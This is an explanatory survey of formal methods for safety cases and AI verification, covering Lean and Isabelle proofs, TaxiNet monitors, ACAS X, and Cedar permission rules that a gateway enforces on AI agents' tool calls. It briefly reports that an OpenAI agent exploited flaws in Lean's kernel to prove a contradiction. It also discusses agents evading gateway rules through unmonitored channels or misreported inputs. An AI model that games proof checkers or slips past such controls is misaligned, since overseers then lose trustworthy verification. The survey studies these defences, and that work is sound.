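| Developers add the rule that handling H2 and H3 handles H23 | yes |
| Reviewers switch on the defeater for that rule | no |
| Developers add evidence that a similar system handled a similar hazard in earlier use | yes |
| Reviewers doubt the similarity and switch on a second defeater | no |
| Both sides agree that at most one of the two defeaters is true | yes |

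The last step requires splitting into cases by which defeater is false, and the counter algorithm cannot do this. In each case, the line of argument containing the false defeater shows that H23 is handled.

That agreement is a strong premise. If each line of argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when their errors are independent, but up to 10% when the same mistake can make both wrong. Rushby suggests justifying such two-legged arguments by showing that the defeaters of the two legs are independent. A PVS proof can use the premise whether or not anyone has shown this.

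A solver can also reason in the opposite direction, assuming that the conclusion is false and looking for the smallest set of defeaters that would explain why, much as diagnostic programs search for faulty parts in a machine. If each of the office assistant's four premises has a defeater, any one is enough to defeat S. Before the final agreement about H23, defeating S required both disputed defeaters. A reviewer with limited time should start with the premises whose failure alone would defeat the argument.

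Rushby warns that a program should check that the premises in use do not contradict one another, although inspecting them by eye was enough in this small example. The developers added several premises during the exchange, and any of these could have introduced a contradiction, whereas switching a premise off could not.

### From a proof to an argument

In 2009 Basir, Denney and Fischer had worked in the other direction in *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, turning proofs that a program had found into safety arguments for engineers to read. Their example was a component of an attitude control system, which keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way. The property proved was initialisation safety, meaning that the software never reads a variable before it has a value.

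A certification tool analyzes the code to derive the formulas that need proof. The theorem prover Muscadet then searches for proofs in natural deduction, a format whose steps resemble ordinary reasoning. Basir and colleagues defined a diagram template for each basic kind of step. A proof of "A and B" becomes a box with two boxes below it, one for A and one for B. When a proof uses "A or B" to reach C, the diagram shows one argument from A to C and another from B to C.

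The tool's most useful feature is that it shows which assumptions a proof used. Muscadet receives one large set of premises made up of facts about arithmetic, rules of the programming language, and assumptions that an engineer wrote by hand, such as that a certain variable holds an angular velocity. A typical proof uses only some of them. The tool finds these by following the proof from the bottom up, and it marks the engineer's own assumptions so that someone can check, for example, whether that variable does hold an angular velocity.

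Basir and colleagues argue that the main danger is errors in the hand-written theory of the application, which checking the proof again would miss. Such errors are much more common than bugs in provers, which do occur but are very rare. Basir and colleagues worry most about contradictory assumptions, because a prover can derive anything from them. The diagram does not expose a contradiction by itself, but if a proof relied on one, the assumptions behind it would be in the displayed list, which is much shorter than the full set of assumptions.

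Most practical proofs contain too many bookkeeping steps to convert directly into usable diagrams. The team removed some of these steps, merged runs of identical ones and collapsed whole branches of routine arithmetic into single boxes. They describe the work as unfinished and did not test whether engineers understood the diagrams better than the original proofs.

### CLARISSA

The American defence research agency DARPA funded a more ambitious attempt by Honeywell, the safety consultancy Adelard, the research institute SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas. *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2023) presents their tools, which support a method called Assurance 2.0. The method requires strict reasoning above the level of the evidence, as Rushby had proposed, and an active search for defeaters.

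The main example is ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, running on a drone that carries out surveillance within a fixed area. The top claim is that the software is fit for purpose. Three branches support this claim: the requirements describe what people want, the software meets the requirements, and it does nothing else that is unacceptable. Parts of the case come from four reusable templates. One lists what a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, must deliver before anyone may conclude that the code has a certain property.

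For each claim, the author fills in three fields: an object ("ArduCopter software"), a property ("fit for purpose") and an environment ("intended environment"). A plugin then turns the whole case into a program for s(CASP), a solver for answer set programming. Each step of the argument becomes a Horn rule with an extra condition for any defeater. In the office example, let D be the doubt that someone could spread a customer record over several messages. The rule for mail becomes:

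SM if G and M and −D

The solver works backwards from the question, a method called goal-directed search. To establish SM, it finds the rule whose conclusion is SM and then tries to establish G, M and −D in turn. Unlike the counter algorithm, it never examines the rules about the web tool, since SM does not depend on them. The resulting explanation is short and contains only the steps that matter for the claim.

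The minus sign stands for strict negation, so −D requires a proof that D is false. The earlier "unless" rules use default negation, written "not D", which is weaker and requires only a failure to prove D. If a reviewer has raised D and nobody has investigated it, neither D nor −D has been proved. The solver then can't derive SM from a rule containing −D, but with "not D" it would derive SM as if the doubt had been resolved. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses strict negation here, so an uninvestigated doubt blocks the claim it challenges.

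Default negation is the right tool for finding gaps. One ArduCopter rule looks for any assessment that the solver cannot prove is complete. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) report that the rule picked out the security assessment, which the case nowhere described as complete. They also include solver output indicating that the software has not been shown to be innocuous, but only to illustrate what a failure looks like.

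CLARISSA's logical check covers only how the steps of a case fit together. A case is valid if every claim used in one step is the conclusion of another or is supported by evidence or an explicit assumption. The drawing tool enforces most of this as the author draws. It does not interpret the wording of the claims, and it treats each step as a premise that people have to judge. If an author draws a step from SM and SW to S and forgets C, the case is still valid, because the step amounts to the premise "SM and SW give S". The validity check also confirms that an evidence document is present, but does not assess its quality.

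Murugesan and colleagues recover some of the missing content with hand-written rules for each field of application. A consistency rule can state that nothing can have residual security risks but no vulnerabilities. An adequacy rule can require three specific kinds of test evidence for a claim about conformance to DO-178C. A similar rule could require an argument about exits to include a claim that the list of exits is complete. That rule would catch the missing C, but only if its author had anticipated the problem. Once written, such rules take little effort to apply to every later version of a case.

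Varadarajan and colleagues treat probability separately. They favour adding up the doubts about all the claims that support a step, the same cautious bound that gave 80% for the office argument. In 2023 they wrote that the tools could derive that a claim is false, but Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 2024 that the implementation did not yet support this.

Murugesan and colleagues admit that filling in three fields for every claim is tedious. They added open-source language models to suggest the entries, with limited success so far. They also tried the method on cases from avionics and nuclear power, and report positive feedback from authors and evaluators. They give no count of errors found and no comparison with reviewers who worked without the tool.

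Work on frontier AI has used the method without the solver. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to arguments written in ordinary English and places them between everyday reasoning and formal proof.

### Safety cases inside a proof assistant

Isabelle/SACM puts the argument and the proofs into one file in the proof assistant Isabelle, whereas CLARISSA attaches a proof about the software to the argument as a document. SACM is an industry standard for representing assurance cases. The example in Isabelle/SACM is a security case for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area and has long been a benchmark for formal methods.

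*Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) covered part of the Tokeneer case and verified one of its security requirements. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) reported a much fuller model with 60 state variables, 38 operations and 30 invariants, which are conditions that must remain true after every operation. Isabelle confirmed several hundred statements that an operation preserves an invariant, and the team verified two further security properties.

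The proofs also revealed that the original formal specification lacked a few invariants, without which the team could not verify Tokeneer. Specialists had carefully written that specification in a mathematical notation, but writing it had not exposed the omission.

Isabelle also enforces the links between arguments and claims, which helps when a system changes. If an engineer deletes a theorem, an argument that refers to it should stop working instead of silently keeping a broken reference. Isabelle can confirm that a step written in English refers to existing claims, but people have to judge whether the step is convincing.

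A group at the University of Toronto went further and tried to prove the steps themselves. *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Murphy, Chechik and colleagues from January 2021, proposed using Lean for this. Later that year, *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments*, by Viger, Murphy and colleagues, described a tool that converts informal claims about a system model into Lean properties, splits them into smaller properties and generates proofs that the split is correct. The group demonstrated the tool on two safety cases from the literature. A tool like this would reject a step from SM and SW to S, provided that the formal definitions of these claims mention the exits, because Lean would be unable to prove that a record cannot leave by a third route.

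More recent work moves the proof into templates. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), each claim is that a model of the system has a certain property, and the main task is to prove whether the smaller claims together imply the larger one. A developer who has proved this once for a template can reuse it for many products. For the office, the template might be "if every exit in the model is safe, then no record leaves the modelled system". When the company adds a calendar tool to the model, the template automatically requires a claim about the calendar, but it doesn't reveal exits that are missing from the model.

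A proof checked in Lean depends on Lean's kernel, which AI systems have started to attack. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.34.0 fixed three flaws that AI testing had found and OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to write two different proofs of a contradiction. A safety case that cites a Lean proof should therefore record the Lean version, and the developer should recheck the proof after such a fix.

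### Trusta

*Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) uses language models to help translate safety arguments into formal logic. It is a desktop program in which every claim can have a formula next to its English text. The program checks each step separately by searching for a counterexample, as a SAT solver does for a whole argument. The SMT solver Z3 handles arithmetic, and other programs handle sets and Horn rules.

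The detailed example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse. It has to stop before it hits an obstacle, but not so sharply that its load slides off. The vehicle drives at up to 1 m/s, detects an obstacle 3 metres ahead, reacts within 0.1 seconds and decelerates by at least 0.18 m/s². In the worst case it covers 0.1 metres before braking and 1²/(2 × 0.18) ≈ 2.78 metres while braking. The total is 2.88 metres, so the claim that it stops in time holds. If the minimum deceleration were 0.17 m/s², the total would be 3.04 metres, and the solver would return a collision as a counterexample. Chen and colleagues say that building the argument made them notice the need for a minimum braking strength and for enough friction under the goods.

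These formulas assume that the obstacle is stationary, although the paper lists people and other vehicles among the obstacles. Two vehicles that approach each other at full speed and detect each other at 3 metres would need up to 5.76 metres between them to stop without colliding. No solver can find this problem, because none of the formulas includes the obstacle's speed.

The language model GPT-3.5 failed to translate five of the argument's 20 sentences. These five contain no explicit quantity, such as "The goods on the shelf will not slide", and people wrote their formulas by hand. Chen and colleagues judged most of the other 15 translations logically coherent. One left out the condition that the reaction time must be greater than zero. People also had to change variable names in 11 of the 15, because the model translated each sentence separately, so the same quantity could be "trolley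 speed" in one formula and v in another. Mismatched names usually cause false alarms, since the solver treats them as unrelated quantities. Using one name for two different quantities is more dangerous, because it can make an invalid step pass.

In one case people changed the claim itself. In the English sentence, the force on the goods is less than 0.5 newtons, and GPT-3.5 translated this faithfully. But the force on a 1 kg load decelerating at 0.5 m/s² is exactly 0.5 newtons, so the sentence does not follow from the other premises. In the final formula, "less than 0.5" became "at most 0.5". The vehicle is just as safe, since friction can hold the goods against a larger force, but the formula no longer matches the English text.

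Trusta can also use a language model to draft the argument. GPT-3.5 produced 23 smaller claims and 13 suggestions for evidence from the top claim about the vehicle. Someone would still have to produce the suggested evidence, such as sensor test reports. Chen and colleagues then compared drafts by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 with 57 fragments of human-written cases from seven fields. The average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%, and 18 fragments matched completely.

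This measures how closely a draft matches human work, not whether it is correct. A draft gets full marks for repeating a human author's mistake and loses marks for including a hazard the author forgot. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a set of slides on how researchers evaluate such tools, notes that many studies score output against something a human made. It asks instead whether finding defeaters with a language model adds to existing safety analysis or replaces it, and at what cost.

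Chen and colleagues also used Trusta in more than a dozen industrial settings and report that it found subtle problems nobody had noticed. They do not say how many it found or how long a manual review would have taken to find them.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

The trials so far have dealt with finished arguments about fairly stable systems, but AI developers may change their data and models every day. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposed attaching machine-readable claims to each dataset, model and tool, and updating them automatically whenever something changes.

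Each claim has six parts: the name of the property, a description, the measurement method, the measured value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the claim applies. One example is a claim that an image classifier has an accuracy of 0.85 under a specified attack. The evidence includes a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes whenever the file does, so an old claim cannot be applied to a changed model unnoticed.

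Three kinds of rule combine the claims. Propagation rules carry a claim through a change, such as an update to a dataset. Aggregation rules merge claims about several components. Dependency rules make a claim about a component conditional on other claims.

The case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its knowledge base has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule takes the weighted average, (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000)/10,000 = 0.92. After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 answers and detects a rise in the error rate from 2% to 5%. Under the policy, the rate must stay below 3%, so the engineers receive an alert. Because the rate is also above 4%, the system returns to its previous version.

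Only some of these rules preserve truth. If accuracy means the share of correct documents, the average of 0.92 is right for the merged collection, but it does not carry over to the chatbot's answers. If most questions concern the new documents, the chatbot will rely mostly on those, only 80% of which are correct.

The aggregation rule for models that vote is less reliable. It gives the group the robustness of its weakest member, which Zhao calls conservative, but a majority vote can do worse than that. Suppose three models are each right on 60% of inputs, and their errors overlap so that exactly two are wrong on 60% of inputs and all three are right on the rest. The majority is then right on only 40% of inputs, although the rule assigns it 60%. A sound rule would bound the majority's error rate by half the sum of the three models' error rates, here (40% + 40% + 40%)/2 = 60%.

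The dependency rule states that if the claim "the system is truthful" is valid, then the data are accurate and the search finds the right documents. These conditions are necessary for truthfulness, but the rule doesn't let anyone infer truthfulness from them, and a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misquote it. Zhao's example policy nevertheless approves the truthfulness claim by checking the evidence for these conditions. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and a theorem prover would reject it.

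The framework is mainly useful for keeping records. It shows which test applies to which version, and after a change it rechecks only the parts that depend on the change. Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept, without measured running times or a comparison with other methods. Zhao also does not prove that true claims about the components yield true claims about the system. Developers could add rules that guarantee this to the same records, but they would have to prove each rule for the components it covers.

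### Translation by language models since 2025

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so Trusta's figures are weak evidence of how well current models translate. The types of error may persist longer. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' formalised requirements against specifications in Lustre, a language for control systems. The mismatches included two misunderstood requirements and two translations that lacked an assumption.

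How much a missing assumption matters depends on where it occurs. The office gate, for example, works only if nothing reaches it in compressed form. If an engineer tries to prove the gate correct and the translation drops this condition, the proof fails and someone will investigate. But if the gate's behaviour is a premise in a larger argument, dropping the condition makes the premise stronger than the evidence allows, and the larger argument passes the check with the error undetected.

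One safeguard is to translate two descriptions into logic separately and have a program check whether the resulting formulas are equivalent. *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification* (2025) explores this for requirements and the test scenarios that a language model generates from them. If the formulas are not equivalent, there is an error in one of the texts or in a translation. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the texts and translations are correct, because the same model may misread both texts in the same way.

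Other tools use logical notation without a solver. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the criteria for reviewing a safety case are written like logical rules, but language models apply them from prompts, and human reviewers are still necessary. This method can catch problems of meaning that CLARISSA's validity check does not cover, such as evidence that is irrelevant to its claim. But the models may misapply the rules, so the method lacks a solver's guarantee. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) focuses on the evidence at the bottom of the argument, which comes from formal analysis of a robot's software model.

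Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a current language model translates a whole safety case into Lean or SMT formulas and experts count the mistakes. Given the proofs of 2026, finding a proof for the translated steps should rarely be the obstacle, but it is still unclear how often a fluent translation slightly changes the original's meaning.

### Sizes, effort and control groups

The trials are hard to compare by size because each team counted something different:

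| Trial | System | Reported size | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVS example | Control system | Three hazards, later four | Wrote every formula and judged the evidence |
| Proofs from Muscadet | Part of an attitude control system | No total given | Wrote the assumptions and the theory of the application |
| CLARISSA | ArduCopter drone | Four reusable templates | Filled in fields, wrote the rules and judged each step |
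| Isabelle/SACM | Tokeneer entry control | 60 state variables, 38 operations, 30 invariants | Modelled the system and wrote the argument |
| Trusta | Warehouse vehicle | 20 sentences | Formalised five sentences and corrected many others |
| Composable Assurance Framework | Retrieval chatbot | Five claims | Chose the measurements, rules and limits |

None of these trials had a control group. The teams built a tool, applied it to one or a few cases and described what they found, usually without recording how many hours the work took. Tokeneer's missing invariants and Rushby's unconnected paragraph are real discoveries, but a careful reader might have made them in the same amount of time. The trials therefore don't rule out Graydon's objection, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, that formalising an argument may not improve it enough to justify the effort.

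A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with the same planted faults, and give only one group the tool. Experimenters could create the faults by slightly altering a good case, as Rushby suggests, but they would need more than one kind. If they delete premise C but leave it as a condition of the rule for S, every solver will detect the gap. If they also remove it from the rule, the case will pass CLARISSA's validity check, and only a tool with a formal definition of "leaves the company" might find the fault. If they leave the argument intact and add an unlisted calendar tool to the office, reviewers will have to examine the office itself to find the fault.

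## AI systems verified part by part

A trained network rarely comes with a description precise enough for a proof. Engineers have still verified several systems that contain one by proving properties of the other parts and replacing the network with something simpler in the proof. The conclusions they can draw depend on the replacement they choose.

### A plane that steers by camera

Boeing developed an experimental system that keeps a plane near the centre line of an airport taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate how far the plane is from the line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

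The controller and a rough model of the plane's movement are easy to describe in logic, but the camera and the network are not. Each image has 360 × 200 pixels, and nobody can write a formula that defines which images a camera would take 2 metres left of the line in any weather. The office gate has the same problem with customer records.

One research group published two ways to avoid this problem in 2023. Both use a simplified model in which the plane's position is one of a few intervals and its heading is left, straight or right.

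Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its answers. These are the rates for the heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
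| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

In the proof, a random draw with these probabilities replaces the network. The model checker PRISM then calculates the chance that the plane breaks a safety limit within a given number of steps. For 30 steps this takes less than a tenth of a second, because the calculation no longer depends on the size of the network.

The first two steps are short enough to work out by hand. The plane starts on the line, heading straight. With the published rates, the controller turns right by mistake about 27% of the time, mostly because the network reads the heading as left. The plane is then right of the line and heading right. The next reading has about a 3.7% chance of causing another right turn, which takes the heading past 35 degrees. So the model fails within two steps about 1% of the time. The real plane's risk is different because in the model a single turn changes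 the heading by a whole category.

The study also tested a guard that checks values inside the network and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of images pass, and on those the network gets the heading right 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after several rejections in a row it stops. The guard lowered the calculated error probabilities. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, but they may not be independent, since low sun could spoil every image for a minute.

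Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images represent future conditions and that those conditions do not change, and the whole calculation depends on this. They also treat the network's errors at each step as independent, although pictures taken moments apart look almost the same and probably mislead the network in the same way.

The model also leaves out errors that never occurred in the test. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, so that mistake has zero probability in the model, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. The group calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but these also ignore such errors, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

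A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), divides the images into bright and dark ones and measures error rates for each group. This allows the analysis to cover a plane that passes from light into shadow, but it still cannot cover snow if none of the images show it.

### The weakest assumption

The second method proves safety without using error rates. It applies the assume-guarantee rule, with the controller and the plane as one component and the camera and the network as the other. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use a program to find the assumption. The program starts by allowing the network any output, then works backwards from every safety violation and removes the sequences of outputs that could lead to one. The remaining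 sequences form the weakest assumption, the least that any network must satisfy to keep the plane safe.

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet satisfies this assumption, so a monitor checks the network's outputs as the plane taxis and stops the plane as soon as they break the assumption. The monitor uses a version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, because the plane's true position isn't available during taxiing.

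With three position intervals, the monitor has seven states. Suppose the network misreads a straight heading as left, and the controller turns right. In this coarse model, the plane is now in the right-hand interval, heading right, and will leave the taxiway or turn too far unless it turns left next. The monitor therefore accepts only readings that make the controller turn left. If the network reports that the plane is on the line and heading straight, the monitor stops the plane.

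The monitor can do this without a position sensor because its seven states match the seven safe combinations of position and heading in the model. It starts from a known position and calculates each new one from the controller's commands. The guarantee is therefore independent of the network, but it relies completely on the model of the plane's movement. On a wet taxiway or in a strong crosswind, the real plane could drift from the position the monitor calculated.

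PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never breaks either safety limit. It also showed that the chance of a stop approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates in the paper's appendix, the monitor stops the plane within the first two steps about 8% of the time, which would make this version of the system nearly useless to passengers.

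The proof also counts every stop as safe. That is reasonable on most taxiways, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested TaxiNet in simulation, gives Boeing's main requirement as staying within 1.5 metres of the line. A model with three position intervals cannot express that requirement, because the middle interval extends 2.7 metres to each side. When the group divided the position into 101 intervals instead, the assumption had 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

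Developers can also use the assumption to see which mistakes matter. When the plane is far to the right and heading right, three of the nine possible readings are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. The group's industrial partner uses such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

| | Error rates | Weakest assumption with a monitor |
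|---|---|---|
| What stands in for the camera and network | Random errors at measured rates | Any outputs that the monitor accepts |
| What the proof gives | The probability of breaking a limit in a given number of steps | No limit is ever broken in the model |
| What it leaves unproved | That future images resemble the test images, and that the plane moves as modelled | That the plane moves as modelled, that it can always stop safely, and that it will reach its destination |

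### Collision avoidance

ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of the system. They proved conditions under which a piece of advice prevents a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

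The same kind of reasoning applies when two aircraft approach each other at the same height and the system tells one pilot to climb 100 feet. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds. The climb rate then grows by 8 feet per second every second until it reaches 25 feet per second. Reaching that rate takes 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet, and the remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. So the advice must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If it comes exactly 10.6 seconds before but the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the aircraft will be only 26 feet apart vertically when they reach that distance.

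A proof can do this with symbols in place of the numbers, so that it covers every speed and delay. It still holds only if the pilot follows the advice within the assumed time and the aircraft responds as the equations describe, without a mechanical fault. It takes positions and speeds as given, so sensor errors need a separate argument. The simplest models also assume that the other aircraft keeps a steady course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make their own decisions.

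Proving the conditions was useful because the table did not always meet them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that the 2015 work showed that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. The formal analysis covered only part of the system, and the team used simulations to examine many of the problems it revealed.

The version for drones, ACAS Xu, uses such a large table that researchers proposed compressing it into neural networks. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on those networks. Unlike TaxiNet, these networks take a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly which inputs a claim covers. But the early proofs were about single pieces of advice, and a network can pass all of them and still cause a collision through a series of turns that each look reasonable.

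To rule this out, the proof has to include how the aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) calculates, step by step, which positions the aircraft can reach if they follow the network's advice, and checks that none is a collision. The paper verified two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, rather than ACAS X itself, because parts of the real system were not public.

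In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) got the opposite result for an early prototype. They started from collisions and worked backwards to find which earlier situations could lead to them. To keep the search finite, they rounded the positions that the network receives. Rounding can produce false alarms, so they made it finer until they found collisions that also happen without rounding.

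The two results are compatible, since they concern different networks and different models of flight. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers* likewise notes that earlier studies both proved and disproved the safety of a neural version of the vertical system, each in special cases. Anyone who cites such a proof in a safety case has to say which network weights it covers and how it assumes the pilot and both aircraft behave.

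*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* divides the work more neatly into two steps. First, a proof about the physics establishes which actions are safe, with no time limit, in each situation. A separate program then checks that the network always chooses one of those actions. This check no longer involves the aircraft's movement, although checking a network is still NP-complete in the worst case. If developers retrain the network, they repeat only this check.

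### Rules that a solver can check

Developers can constrain a language model with rules, as the office assistant's gate does, and prove properties of those rules, even though nobody has equations that predict what the model will do next.

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. A request succeeds only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. To enforce premise W, that the web tool cannot upload anything, the company could add one rule that forbids everyone from uploading, and no later permission could override it.

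*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language restricted so that an SMT solver can analyze the rules written in it. Rules have no general loops or side effects, so every decision finishes. A type checker checks each rule before it is used, to catch errors such as looking up the owner of something that has no owner.

Groups were harder to handle. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow such circles, so the rule never applies. A solver without this constraint will construct a company with a circle and report a false counterexample. Adding the constraint that no group belongs to itself would exclude such cases, but statements about every group make the problem undecidable, and the solver may time out.

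Cutler and colleagues observed that a rule can refer to only a finite number of people and groups, and that stating the conditions for those is enough. In the example, the conditions are that A does not belong to itself, and that if A belongs to B, it also belongs to everything B belongs to. If A and B belonged to each other, A would belong to itself, which contradicts the first condition. This translation makes the questions decidable, and the solver neither misses real counterexamples nor reports false ones.

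Developers can then ask, for instance, whether a new set of rules permits exactly the same requests as the old one. In three sample applications, translating and answering this question took about 75 milliseconds on average. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of mistakes that this kind of analysis finds. One rule uses "and" where it should use "or", so it permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum" and therefore never permits any.

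### What Lean has proved about Cedar

Cedar's developers modeled the language in the proof assistant Lean and proved, among other things, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule that permits it. Lean can check the proofs and compile the models in about three minutes, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). The work also revealed several bugs in Cedar's design.

In 2024, the proof that the translation for the solver is correct existed only on paper. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) completed it in Lean and extended it to the whole language. The proofs run to 21,747 lines, almost ten for each line of the model, and took about 500 hours to write. Adding five kinds of analysis with their proofs then took one working day. A tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications.

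The proof does not cover the SMT solver or the Rust software that AWS runs. AWS compares the Rust software with the Lean version every day on random inputs, and by 2024 such tests had found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar. The tests are good evidence that the two versions agree, but they could miss a rare input on which the versions differ.

Cedar is widely used. AWS relies on it in its own products, and AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads. AWS also runs Zelkova, an analysis tool for an older and simpler rule language, a billion times a day, but Torlak notes that Zelkova lacks Cedar's formal proof. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) describes what appears to be another AWS system, an engine that makes a billion decisions a second.

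### Permissions for AI agents

AWS released Cedar rules for AI agents in preview in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made them generally available in March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the rules. The language model's reasons for making a call cannot override a rule, because the gateway does not read them.

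The model can take any action the rules permit. If a rule permits only refunds below $500, the proof guarantees that no refund of $500 or more passes through the gateway. The agent could still refund the wrong customer or pay out $499 a hundred times.

A rule is also only as reliable as its inputs. In another of AWS's examples, the agent may give a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot change, but the number of items comes from the model. If the model supplies 50 for an order of 5, the rule permits the discount, and only a check in the ordering system would catch the error.

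The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that where a system enforces its rules determines which actions it can detect and block. In the office assistant example, premise C concerns this problem. If an agent can run code with its own internet connection, a record can leave through that connection even if the gateway's rules are perfect.

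Cedar also has no memory of earlier requests, so it cannot by itself detect someone who sends half a customer record in each of two messages. The survey lists newer tools that check the history of an agent's actions, including one that applies Datalog rules to a graph of events. These tools can connect the two messages if they observe both.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes using a language model to translate an English safety policy for a medical-records agent into the policy language Cedar. An earlier team had programmed 23 of the policy's 88 rules by hand. Cedar's tools checked the drafts for contradictions and rules without effect, and a second language model judged whether the drafts matched the English. The three researchers work for a company that develops such controls.

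Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions and counted how many the new rules would have stopped. In one set of ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a medical record in 86 sessions, and the rules blocked 85 of them. They present this as broad coverage of the policy, but the tasks involved no attacks, and a hospital could not use an agent that is blocked from making almost any change to a record. The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's identity and ask for confirmation before writing. An agent that learned to do both might complete far more tasks, but replaying old sessions cannot test this.

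The rules also stopped many sessions in which the agent only looked things up. In another set of ordinary tasks, the agent never tried to write in 94 of the 173 blocked sessions. The study did not measure how much useful work was left, and it cites excessive strictness as a reason developers switch such protections off.

Solvers can catch only some errors in translating an English policy into Cedar rules. They can detect a rule that permits nothing or everything. But if the English policy limits refunds to $500 and the Cedar rule sets the limit at $5,000, the solver will not detect the error, because the rule is consistent.

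### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of verification to AI in general. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a proof of the probability that it does.

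The taxiing study already has this form on a small scale, with a model of the plane's movement, a limit of 8 metres and PRISM as the verifier. Cedar has a specification and a solver but hardly any model of the world, so its proofs do not extend past the gateway to what a refund does afterwards.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as its first director. Under the plan, people and AI systems would build a detailed model of one application area, such as an electricity grid. An AI system would then design a controller for it and supply a proof. If real conditions stopped matching the model during use, a simpler backup controller would take over, much as the monitor stops the plane on the taxiway.

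Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof is about symbols and guarantees something about the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. For many of the dangers people most want to exclude, Dickson argued, no sufficiently accurate model exists, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. To prove a new molecule harmless, for example, an engineer would need a model of the human body that covers everyone who might be exposed to the molecule.

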